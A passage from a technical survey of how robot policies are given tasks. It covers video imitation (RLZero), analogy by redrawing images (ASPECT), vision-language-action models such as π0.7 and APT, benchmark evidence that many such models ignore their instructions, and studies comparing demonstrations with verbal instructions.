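It is hard to write a reward formula for an instruction such as "strut like a horse". Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RLZero*, generate a video of the behaviour and have the agent imitate it. Their system works in three steps:

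1. **Imagine.** A video model generates frames from the instruction. It learned from the agent's own recordings, without captions, to reconstruct a clip from a vector. A separate model trained on internet videos gives clips and sentences comparable vectors, so the video model can also start from a sentence.
2. **Project.** For each frame, a program searches the recordings for the picture that looks most similar. It compares short series of frames, because one frame doesn't show speed. The matching recordings also contain the positions and velocities of the joints.
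3. **Imitate.** The program averages B(s) over the matching states and uses the result as z.

The last step follows from the formula above if the reward for a state, r(s), is the state's frequency in the video divided by its frequency in the recordings. When the program averages r(s)B(s) over the recordings, the recorded frequencies cancel, leaving the average of B(s) over the states in the video. The agent needs no reward from a person and no further training.

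Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 instructions on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. GPT-4o compared a video of each run with one of a baseline policy trained on image-similarity rewards like those of Rocamonde and colleagues. RLZero won 104 of the 125 comparisons (83.2 percent). GenRL, which also generates a video but trains a new policy for each instruction, won 96 (76.8 percent). RLZero's larger advantage was speed. It produced a policy in about 25 seconds, while GenRL took 3 to 5 hours on a graphics card.

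A win means only that the run matched the instruction better than the baseline did, and the baseline was weak. Three other methods based on image or video similarity won between 40 and 51 percent of their comparisons with it. GPT-4o's preferences are also only a substitute for human preferences. RLZero won all five runs for "walk like a human", but two of five when the cheetah had to lie down.

RLZero can also skip the first step and imitate an existing video. In 17 tests with clips from YouTube and video generators, it beat another imitation method in 80 percent of runs with a two-dimensional stick figure and in every run with a three-dimensional humanoid. The clips showed people, a cartoon and a cat doing a handstand, so the demonstrator's body doesn't have to match the agent's.

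Each step can fail. The video model is small and sensitive to the wording of the instruction, and it generated unsuitable videos for "kick" and "raise hand while standing in place". The image search sometimes matches the background instead of the body. It also confuses body parts that look alike, such as the head and legs of a simple walking robot. A developer can find these faults by looking at the generated video and the matching pictures. When the team computed z directly from the instruction, without a video, the win rate on the walking robot fell from 91.4 to 65.7 percent.

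Sikchi and colleagues present imitation as a way to avoid reward hacking, because the agent tries to match a particular behaviour instead of maximising reward. This helps only if the video shows the right behaviour. The averaging also discards the order of the frames, which matters little for a pose or a repeated step but could be a problem for "open the drawer, then put the cup in it".

RLZero needs a lot of recordings, though they don't have to come with text. For each of three bodies, it used 5 million steps collected by a program that seeks out unfamiliar states. For the stick figure, it used 10 million such steps, plus 2 million from agents that were learning to walk and run. Those agents were rewarded for specific tasks, so not all of the data came from undirected exploration.

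### Describing a new situation as an old one

An agent that can pick up a blue box already has most of the skills it needs to pick up a yellow rubber duck. When the agent encounters a duck, the system in *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) shows it a picture of the same room with a blue box in the duck's place, so that it can use those skills.

The system starts with a caption of the current observation, such as "a yellow duckie is visible at 1.0 units". A language model receives the caption, the old task and the new one, and replaces the duck with a blue box. An image network then draws the scene to match the new caption. It takes the layout from the original picture and the objects from the text, and its training includes a penalty for storing information about the objects in the layout. Finally, the old policy chooses an action based on the new picture:

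π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | Ψ(s))

Here Ψ(s) is the redrawn observation. If the new task is to pick up the duck and avoid the blue box, the language model turns the duck into a blue box and the blue box into a green ball, which the agent has learned to avoid.

Palattuparambil and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid (a flat world of coloured cells), MiniWorld (a three-dimensional room) and a simulation with fragile objects. The table shows how many of 10 target objects the agent picked up on average. "Reversed" means the agent must avoid the object it originally learned to pick up.

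| Test | Old policy, unchanged | ASPECT, no practice | Limited practice | Practice until fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, new object | 0.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 (50,000 steps) | 9.6 |
| MiniGrid, reversed | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 (50,000 steps) | 9.8 |
| MiniWorld, new object | 2.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 (20,000 steps) | 10.0 |
| MiniWorld, reversed | 2.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 (20,000 steps) | 9.8 |
| Fragile objects | 2.8 | 9.6 | 6.6 (10,000 steps) | 9.8 |

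These results roughly indicate how many interaction steps a description can replace. In the first MiniGrid test, the description helped more than 50,000 steps of practice did, but slightly less than full training. In MiniWorld, 20,000 steps of practice almost made up for the missing description.

But the number of steps saved depends on how slowly the other agent learns. In the MiniGrid test, the agent has to find out that it should pick up a purple box and still avoid a green ball. An agent trained on many such tasks could learn this by trying each object, which would take 1.5 tries on average by the formula for guessing between two goals. The fine-tuned policy needs so many steps because it has to adjust a network to an unfamiliar picture and gets a reward only when it succeeds. The 50,000 steps therefore measure the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, and an agent that explores well might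 need far fewer.

ASPECT also receives more than a description of the task. In the main tests, a program fills in the captions from the simulator's data on each object's type and position. In MiniWorld, the team also tried captions from a vision-language model, and ASPECT did equally well, picking up 8.4 to 8.6 objects. But that model received the same data along with the picture, and the team corrected or replaced inaccurate captions. A real robot would have to recognise the objects and estimate their positions itself.

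The new tasks are also similar to the old ones by design. Palattuparambil and colleagues define two tasks as analogous if replacing the objects doesn't change the effects of any action or any of the rewards. A blue box can stand in for a duck if the same movements pick up both, but not for a cup of coffee, which the agent has to keep upright.

Even with a correct analogy, small errors in the redrawn picture can add up. The team proves that the loss in expected return is at most

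2 · L · Q_max · ε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the largest difference between the redrawn and the ideal picture, L measures how strongly such a difference changes the policy's action probabilities, and Q_max is the largest possible expected return. Suppose success pays 1, so that Q_max = 1, and γ = 0.99. The limit then reaches 1, a complete loss, as soon as L · ε is 0.005, which means that the errors shift half a percentage point of probability from one action to another. The agents did much better than this worst case, so the tests say more about the method's reliability than the proof does.

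The image network sometimes fails to draw the replacement object. It also produces distorted pictures when an object is very close to the camera, and the agent has to get close to an object to pick it up.

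## Language instructions in large robot models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs motor commands. A VLA turns a sentence into movement within one system, whereas ASPECT needs a language model, an image network and an old policy. Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, hoping the robot will follow instructions that its own training recordings don't cover.

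### From a sentence to a movement

BC-Z, one of T2DA's competitors above, was an early attempt at this. Eric Jang and colleagues published it in 2022 and trained it on 100 tasks that people had demonstrated by remote control. A pretrained text encoder turned each instruction into a vector, and the policy learned to act on this vector and the camera image. The robot could perform 24 tasks that no one had demonstrated, with an average success rate of 44 percent. Most of these tasks combined familiar actions and objects in new ways. A person could also show the task in a video, because the team had trained a video encoder to produce the vector of the matching sentence. On new tasks, videos worked less well than sentences.

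BC-Z's text encoder was trained only on text, so the model could learn to connect the word "sponge" with the sight of one only from robot recordings. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a vision-language model, which has already learned such connections from captions and web pages.

π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a well-documented example. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion parameters that works in a loop:

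1. A vision encoder turns the images from up to four cameras into tokens, which are vectors that each describe a small part of the input. The words of the instruction become tokens too.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes all the tokens. The word tokens can draw on the image tokens, so the vector for "spoon" can come to include where the spoon is.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the results to compute the next 50 commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the company's robots.
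4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again with new images.

The action expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method in T2DA-D. It starts with random numbers A in place of the 50 commands and repeats the update

A ← A + δ · v

where the network computes the velocity v from A, the images and the instruction. π0.7 takes five steps, so δ is 0.2. If one of the numbers starts at −0.5 and the right command is 1.5, the ideal velocity is 2.0, and five steps of 0.4 cover the distance. The instruction can affect the movement only by changing v.

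Internet data might help a robot follow an instruction such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", even if no robot recording contains this phrase. The robot can do this if the vision-language model connects the phrase with the spoon in the picture, and the action expert has learned to pick up things like spoons and uses what the vision-language model provides. Training the action expert can damage the larger vision-language model's knowledge, so Ai and colleagues block the training signal that would flow back to it from the action expert.

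### What goes into π0.7's prompt

Earlier models in the π series received a short description of the task. π0.7's prompt can have several more parts:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Where it comes from when the robot works |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The user |
| Current step | Pick up the peeler | A separate language policy, or a person |
| Subgoal images | The peeler in the gripper, seen from several cameras | An image model with 14 billion parameters |
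| Speed | 8,000 time steps | A fast value from recordings of the task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | No | Always no |

The subgoal images supply details that the words leave out. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture of the gripper on the handle does. The image model generates new pictures whenever the step changes, and otherwise every four seconds. It was trained on internet images before robot data, so it brings in more outside knowledge.

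The labels for speed, quality and mistakes serve the same purpose as the returns in TG-DT's descriptions. They let the team train on clumsy and failed runs without teaching the robot to be clumsy. To test this, Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, each time with and without the labels. The robot kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but more data could make it worse when the labels were left out.

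During training, parts of the prompt are randomly left out, so the model also works with only some of them. A user can therefore give it only a sentence and the standard settings.

### Tasks without demonstrations

The team tested π0.7 in 14 scenarios across four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions in a row, and π0.7 followed many more of them than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6. On a desk with assorted objects, all three models could "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better with phrases such as "the fruit on the largest plate". Subgoal images further improved its performance on such phrases.

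In two tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what the recordings show. In the training data, robots clear a table by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but the first test instruction was to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In the second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, but the team had only recorded moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did far better than the older models on both tests, although it needed subgoal images for the microwave task.

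It also did several short tasks for which the team had collected no robot data, including pressing down a coffee maker's plunger, scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan. Overall, Ai and colleagues reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent on unseen tasks and unseen task-robot pairings, compared with over 90 percent on many familiar tasks.

The most precise figures concern a new body, not a new task. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with subgoal images. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. (That figure can't come from exactly 30 attempts, since 24 successes would be 80.0 percent and 25 would be 83.3.)

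Variety in the training data seems to matter for new tasks, as it did in Patel and colleagues' drawing experiment. When the team removed the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks, performance on new short tasks fell substantially, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

### Talking a robot through a new task

Longer tasks are harder. In a video accompanying Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), the robot gets a single instruction, to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts it does part of the task, but it doesn't finish.

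The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. Ai and colleagues call this language coaching. They also coached the robot through emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. Again, π0.7 did much better than the older models, which mostly failed to follow the coach's instructions.

The paper reports these results as task progress and doesn't state the number of attempts. Loading the air fryer is worth four points, one each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the door. A robot that opened the air fryer and picked up the potato but got no further would score 50 percent, so average progress can be much higher than the share of attempts that complete the task.

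Coaching takes more effort than writing a description, because someone has to watch the robot for up to five minutes and give each instruction at the right moment. But the coach doesn't need to know how to steer a robot. The team used the coaching sessions to train a language policy that gives the step-by-step instructions in the coach's place. On five tasks, the robot then worked alone about as well as it had with a coach, and nobody had to record new movements.

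The task's novelty is debatable. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, and some episodes in the public DROID collection. The company describes them as quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Those steps make up most of the task, which used a potato instead of a bottle.

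Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills, and that a user won't care where the skills came from. That is reasonable for a user with an air fryer, but the source of the skills matters more to someone with an appliance that no one has recorded, because the results don't show how well π0.7 would do without that DROID clip.

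The wording of an instruction also matters. One of the researchers told a reporter that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 percent of the time, and that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised this to 95 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. These figures come from an interview, not the paper. If they are accurate, the robot already had the skill, but the first description did not elicit it. The half hour was also a kind of exploration, in which a person tried different wordings and watched what the robot did.

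### When the scene gives the task away

Other researchers have found that many VLAs barely use their instructions. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks used to test nearly every VLA. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in where the objects start. Leading models succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

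*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and model variants, changing one thing at a time. Moving the camera cut the success rate of one model, π0, from 94 percent to 16. Rewriting the instructions lowered success less, by 25 points on average. The losses varied widely between models, with OpenVLA losing 50 points and its successor OpenVLA-OFT losing 16.

A model might succeed with rewritten instructions because it interprets them correctly or because it ignores them. To test this, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. In the suite where the robot puts groceries in a basket, the success rate hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually did the original task.

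Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour when the instruction was to pick up salad dressing:

- When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the robot still picked up the dressing.
- When they put a can of soup where the dressing had been, it picked up the soup.
- When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air.

How much a policy needs the instruction depends on whether the scene reveals the task. In the grocery suite, LIBERO-Object, each layout goes with one task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that ignores the instruction must behave the same way in all ten, and if the goals exclude one another, its average success can't exceed 10 percent.

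*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contains a test that fits this limit. The researchers replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and ran π0 with a method of their own for steering it:

| Suite | Success with a generic command |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 96.2% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 79.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 69.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 5.4% |

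This makes one of Fei and colleagues' findings hard to explain. They report that blank instructions significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only in the suite of long tasks, yet a drop in LIBERO-Goal also seems unavoidable.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026), a larger replication, supports the main result but shows that models differ. It tested OpenVLA-OFT in 21,350 episodes and then repeated the comparison with π0.5. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time with unreadable instructions. π0.5's success rate fell to between 62 and 72 percent, so it did use the instructions, although it often succeeded without readable ones.

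LIBERO may also exaggerate the problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that the words in an instruction influence the predicted actions, and suggests that LIBERO's simple scenes understate how much. This doesn't show that the models understand the instructions, since the researchers note that they didn't test whether the actions changed in the right way.

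### Why training favours the picture

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain the problem with the same measure of information that UNICORN uses. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. It can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image.

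If 99 of 100 recordings with the same layout have the instruction to put the soup in the basket and one has a different instruction, H(ℓ | v) is only 0.08 bits, so a policy that ignores the words does almost as well in training as one that uses them. With ten equally likely instructions for the same scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, H(ℓ | v) is 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the words does much worse.

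Robot recordings tend to resemble the first case. A run contains hundreds of images but one instruction, and an open drawer in the picture usually means that the robot should close it. The task can then be inferred from the picture, just as it could be inferred from the direction of travel in the corridor problem.

The inequality shows that a network can do almost as well when it ignores the words, but not that training will produce such a network. Xu, Zhu and colleagues also assume that a network trained from random weights tends towards the simpler solution. More data of the same kind wouldn't change the argument, but recordings of different tasks in the same scene would.

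### Instructions that work like labels

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five models almost always went to the place where the requested object had been in training, so these models do not simply ignore the words. π0.5 reached the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts.

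Asking for a different object in the original scene distinguished two kinds of mistake. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location for the scene's usual task, whatever the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes, although it was now somewhere else, and π0.5 did so most of the time. The π0 models do respond to the words, but they use "butter" as a label for a place on the table, which is little better than the task numbers in Beck and colleagues' example.

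π0.5 had the information it needed. When the researchers moved an object, the tokens for its name drew strongly on the part of the image where it now was. To find out why the arm still went elsewhere, they blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action. One passes through the image, where the tokens that match the object's name carry its location to the action expert. The other leads directly from the words to the action expert.

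| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The count for the unchanged model is lower than 42 because this test left out cases in which the arm might have reached the object by luck. The route through the image guides the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it back to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in those scenes, so the ordinary benchmark can't reveal the conflict.

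The team used this to correct the robot without any training. At each flow-matching step, a program computes how much each route changes the velocity v. It then replaces v with

v + α · v_image − v_direct

where v_image and v_direct are the two changes and α sets how much to strengthen the route through the image. When objects had moved, success on LIBERO-Object rose from 16.6 to 40.8 percent, while performance on the original tasks stayed about the same. The robot still failed more often than it succeeded.

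### Learning to move before learning the words

APT, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, changes the training instead. It builds on Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

Here p(a | v) is the probability of an action given only the image, and L is the probability of the instruction given the image and the action. Suppose that in scenes with a cup and a bowl, robots picked up the cup 70 percent of the time and the bowl 30 percent. The instruction "pick up the bowl" has a probability of 0.9 if the arm moves to the bowl and 0.02 if it moves to the cup. The products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the bowl and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for the cup. After normalizing, the policy should choose the bowl 95 percent of the time, even though robots picked up the cup more often.

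APT doesn't compute the two factors separately, but its training follows the same order:

1. The action expert learns from images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen and the instructions hidden. It learns which movements make sense in a scene.
2. The developers add new layers to the action expert, let it use the instructions and train the whole system on all the data. Adjustable gates control how much the vision-language model contributes to each layer.
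3. The system trains on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues argue that after the first stage, the network can reduce its error further only by using the words. This isn't quite a proof, because by their own inequality the improvement still available from the words is small, and it is equally small for a network that starts from scratch. The difference is that the first stage has already used up the easier gains from the image. Only experiments can show whether that is enough to make the network use the words.

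The best evidence is a simulated pick-and-place test in which the researchers varied only the training. Their system succeeded with 84 percent of unseen objects when training included the first stage and 56 percent when it did not. π0.5 succeeded with 70 percent.

The LIBERO-PRO tests used the two changes that make a memorised movement fail. The table shows the average success over the four suites. LangForce is another method that is meant to strengthen the link between words and actions.

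| Model | Objects moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

APT does best on both tests, but its average depends heavily on one suite, LIBERO-Spatial, where it scored 62 percent on each. On the other three suites, it succeeded between 10 and 24 percent of the time. With moved objects in LIBERO-Object, it reached 24 percent, while Zhang, Li and colleagues got 40.8 percent from π0.5 without retraining it. On the original LIBERO tasks, APT and π0.5 are almost level, at 96.1 and 96.9 percent.

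The team also compared the two models on a real robot arm, after training each on 30 demonstrations per task:

| Pick-and-place test | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| New objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| New objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| **All tests with new objects** | **36 of 80** | **61 of 80** |

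The difference of 25 successes is too large to be chance, but the 80 trials involved only two new objects, and every instruction followed the same pattern with a new noun. Besides the order of training, the systems also differ in their vision-language models and in how they represent movements, so the simulated comparison is better evidence for the method itself.

In another experiment, the robot had to put certain items in a box and close it, and also put another object on a plate. When it received the two instructions one after the other, π0.5 and APT did about equally well, even with unfamiliar wording. When a single prompt contained both, APT still did well, but π0.5 nearly always failed, typically because it tried to put everything in the box. π0.5's difficulty was therefore in working out which part of a long instruction applied at the moment, and a coach who gives one step at a time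 removes that difficulty.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues didn't compare APT with π0.7, and the published tests of π0.7 use Physical Intelligence's own robots and tasks. π0.7's success at putting dishes in the rubbish bin suggests that it relies less on the scene than π0.5 does. The size of the difference would be easier to judge if both models had been tested on the same altered scenes.

### Dream-1

Some newer models build on video generators, rather than on models of pictures and text, and learn to predict both the robot's actions and what will happen in the scene. Dream Labs released one in October 2026, Dream-1, which it calls a world action model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that Dream-1 can control two-armed robots that are new to it, on new tasks, without demonstrations or further training. Customers send it camera images and an instruction over the internet and get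 actions back, from $3 an hour.

If that holds up, specifying a task by description would no longer require recordings of the robot that will perform it. In February, the same team reported that an earlier model needed only 30 minutes of such recordings before the robot could attempt new tasks.

The evidence for Dream-1 consists of company demonstrations. The clips show robots at 12 partner sites and in the company's own rooms folding shirts, hanging up a mug and putting an egg in a carton. For 27 simulated robots, the company shows up to five runs each and says it selected them. The clips show that the model can sometimes do these tasks on quite different machines, including a research robot from 18 years ago. They don't show how often it succeeds, because a task that works once in fifty tries can produce the same clip as one that works nine times in ten.

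The companies behind GEN-1.5 and S1, the models that take a demonstration as a prompt, also tested their own models, but they reported success rates. Outsiders can measure Dream-1's success rates themselves, since anyone with a suitable robot can rent the model. They could start by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object, a test that most VLAs failed on LIBERO.

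## What a description leaves unsaid, and how demonstrations and questions supply it

A robot can follow an instruction exactly and still get the task wrong, because instructions rarely include everything the speaker wants. Researchers call a description underspecified when it fits several tasks or several ways of doing one. Paxton's example is "put away the groceries", which leaves out where the milk goes, how the owner likes the labels arranged, and that all the jars belong against one side of the fridge.

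These are preferences that the speaker left out. The same sentence has other gaps too, and they need different remedies:

| What is missing | Example | Demonstration | Trial run | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the words refer to | Whether the bag by the door is part of the groceries | Shows it | Helps only if someone corrects mistakes | Settles it |
| The speaker's preferences | Milk in the fridge door, jars on the left | Shows one arrangement, but not the rule behind it | Helps only if someone judges the result | Settles it, if the robot asks about the right thing |
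| Movements that are hard to describe | How to slide a full egg box onto a crowded shelf | Shows them | Works if the robot can tell success from failure | Helps little |
| Facts the speaker doesn't know | A fridge drawer has jammed | Helps only if someone records it in this kitchen after the drawer jams | Reveals them | Helps only if somebody else knows |

An agent can discover a jammed drawer in a trial run because the drawer won't open, but it can't easily discover the owner's preferences that way. Milk on the wrong shelf stays just as cold, so the agent gets no sign of the mistake until the owner complains.

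### The case for showing

Paxton argues that language is the wrong way to give a robot a physical task, because words are symbols and the physical world has few ready-made symbols for things like the way a person arranges jars. He thinks the ideal specification is a single demonstration on the same hardware, since it shows how the robot should move at every moment. He notes that people who want to fix a dryer watch a video instead of reading an encyclopedia, and concludes that robots should take videos as prompts.

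Skild AI has the strongest evidence for this view. The company trained two kinds of policy on the same data, with the same design apart from the prompt. One kind received a video of the task and the other an instruction. These are the shares of steps they completed:

| Test | Training data | Video | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Unseen tasks | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

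Instructions did better than videos on familiar tasks when data was scarce, probably because a few words are enough to select a practised skill, while a video contains many details that a network can wrongly learn to rely on. With more data, the video policy did better on familiar tasks too. On unseen tasks, the video policy did far better. According to Skild AI, a policy that has never flipped a pancake has no movement to connect with the words "flip the pancake", while a video shows the movement.

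The 9 percent may understate how well language instructions can work. Skild AI doesn't specify whether the language policy received one sentence for the whole task or one for each step, and coaching π0.7 step by step made a large difference. But a coach would still have to describe the pancake flip in words.

The usual reply to Paxton is that a demonstration is also ambiguous, since many goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot watches its owner put a carton of milk in the fridge door. The rule might be that milk goes there, or all drinks, or all cartons, or anything tall. Paxton's ideal demonstration determines the movement exactly but not the rule, which the robot needs in order to decide where to put a bottle of orange juice.

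### How people teach each other

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two methods directly. Pairs of people played a game in which a learner had eight seconds to collect objects with a simple robot character. Each object's value depended on its shape and colour. The learner could see the shapes and colours but not the values. All teachers could see the values, but only some could also see the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either sent written messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table shows the average final scores, out of a maximum of 186.

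| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw did not help on average. These teachers had to write things like "top left corner is the best", which doesn't help in the next round. Demonstrations worked either way, because a teacher could collect valuable objects and leave the learner to notice what they had in common.

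But demonstrations conveyed a cruder version of the rule. For half the players, the best objects were pink circles, and watching a teacher collect one doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the combination matters. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour. Only those who received messages from teachers with a full view weighted the combination correctly.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, tested whether the rule's complexity matters. Its objects came in two colours, two shapes and two fills, which makes eight kinds. Each kind was worth either 1 or −1, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A demonstration that reveals the values of four kinds still leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, while the sentence "triangles are good and squares are bad" leaves only one.

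At the end, the 208 learners gave the value of each kind of object. Sumers and colleagues estimated by regression that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for rules with one feature, 2.3 for rules like "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and 3.6 for the most complex rules. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

The team then hid the shapes, colours and fills from some teachers, as in the earlier study. This again hurt teaching by language badly, but not teaching by demonstration. Most people found the simple rules easy. With the harder rules, teachers who gave demonstrations still found the task easy, but their learners found it hard. Demonstrating therefore leaves most of the work of inferring the rule to the learner, which is a problem if the learner is a robot that infers rules less well than a person.

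In the kitchen, "jars go on the left unless they are open" is quick to say but would take several demonstrations to convey. A description loses this advantage when the speaker has no words that the robot can connect with what it sees. According to the RAI Institute's *Show, Don't Tell*, vision-language models meant to find any object a user describes did poorly on unfamiliar objects. The institute's robot instead receives a video of a person sorting the objects. A program trains a detector on whatever the person picked up, without anyone having to name the objects, and the robot repeats the sorting somewhere else.

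People can also make their demonstrations less ambiguous. In an experiment from 2016, described in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), participants moved across a grid of tiles, some of them coloured. Some participants only had to do the task, while others had to show it to a learner. Those showing it visited a wider variety of safe tiles and spent more time on the coloured ones, which the learner was unsure about. They also returned more often to tiles they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task.

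A robot can't rely on such help. In the 2023 game, 75 percent of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score for the round. A policy trained on ordinary recordings might also treat a teacher's extra steps as part of the task. If the owner taps the fridge door twice to draw attention to it, the robot may tap it twice every time.

### One policy for instructions and videos

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) turns a video generator into a robot policy that accepts either an instruction or a video of a person as a prompt. One network predicts the next moment of robot video from the prompt and what has happened so far, and another works out the motor commands that would produce it. The human video affects the commands only through this prediction.

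To train it, the team needed videos of people paired with recordings of robots doing the same task. Few such pairs exist, so they generated the human videos. Starting from a robot recording, a series of AI models described the task, drew a human hand in place of the gripper and produced a video of the hand doing the task, often in a different room with different objects. This gave them 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks.

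Training also had to stop the policy from ignoring the human video, because a network can usually predict the next moment of a familiar task from the last few moments alone. Extra networks therefore had to predict four later moments from the policy's internal representation during training. They couldn't see the video, so the representation had to include information from it. Without this step, success on new tasks fell from 47.0 to 28.6 percent.

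The main test consisted of 300 attempts at each of seven simulated tasks that were absent from training, such as opening a microwave and stacking three blocks.

| Model | Prompt | General robot training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-Action | Instruction | None | 11.0% |
| Zero-WAM without general training | Human video | None | 36.4% |
| LingBot-VA | Instruction | Many recordings | 17.5% |
| Zero-WAM, text-only version | Instruction | Many recordings, balanced across tasks | 39.4% |
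| Zero-WAM | Human video | The same | 47.0% |

Zhou and colleagues' text-only version, which never received a human video, already beats LingBot-VA by 22 points, most of the 29.5-point lead they emphasise for the full model. The videos added the other 7.5 points, so they helped much less than balancing the data to keep a few common tasks from dominating it. The text-only version is a separately trained model, and the team doesn't report how well the full model does with only an instruction.

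Videos added 25.4 points for models without general robot training, so the advantage of using videos shrank as training became broader. On Skild AI's unseen tasks, the advantage grew instead. The tasks may explain the difference. "Open the microwave" is easy to put into words and resembles many other tasks in a large collection of recordings, while neither is true of a pancake flip. The team also generated its simulated test videos from robot recordings of the same seven tasks, so a robot had already solved each task before anyone specified it, whereas a user would have to film the task.

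The team also tested a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts per task. Zero-WAM received human videos and LingBot-VA received detailed written descriptions.

| Task | Zero-WAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 16 | 13 |
| Move three objects in a given order | 10 | 3 |
| Insert two table legs into given holes | 5 | 0 |

The two models differ in their training as well as their prompts, so these results can't show how much the videos contributed. A sentence can easily state the order of three objects or which hole a coloured leg goes in, but it is hard to describe how to get the leg into the hole.

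### Using both at once

Zero-WAM's tests used a video or an instruction, never both, although the two tend to leave out different things. Suppose a robot has to learn which groceries go in the fridge door and on which of its four shelves. If the owner puts a carton of milk on the second shelf, the robot can't tell whether milk, drinks or tall things belong there. The instruction "drinks go in the fridge door" doesn't specify which shelf. Together, the demonstration and the instruction leave only one possibility, that drinks go on the second shelf.

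Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, built a system on this idea, called DeL-TaCo. Its task representation joins two vectors:

h = [h_demo, h_lang]

One encoder computes h_demo from two or four frames of a demonstration, and a pretrained text encoder computes h_lang from the instruction. The policy receives both.

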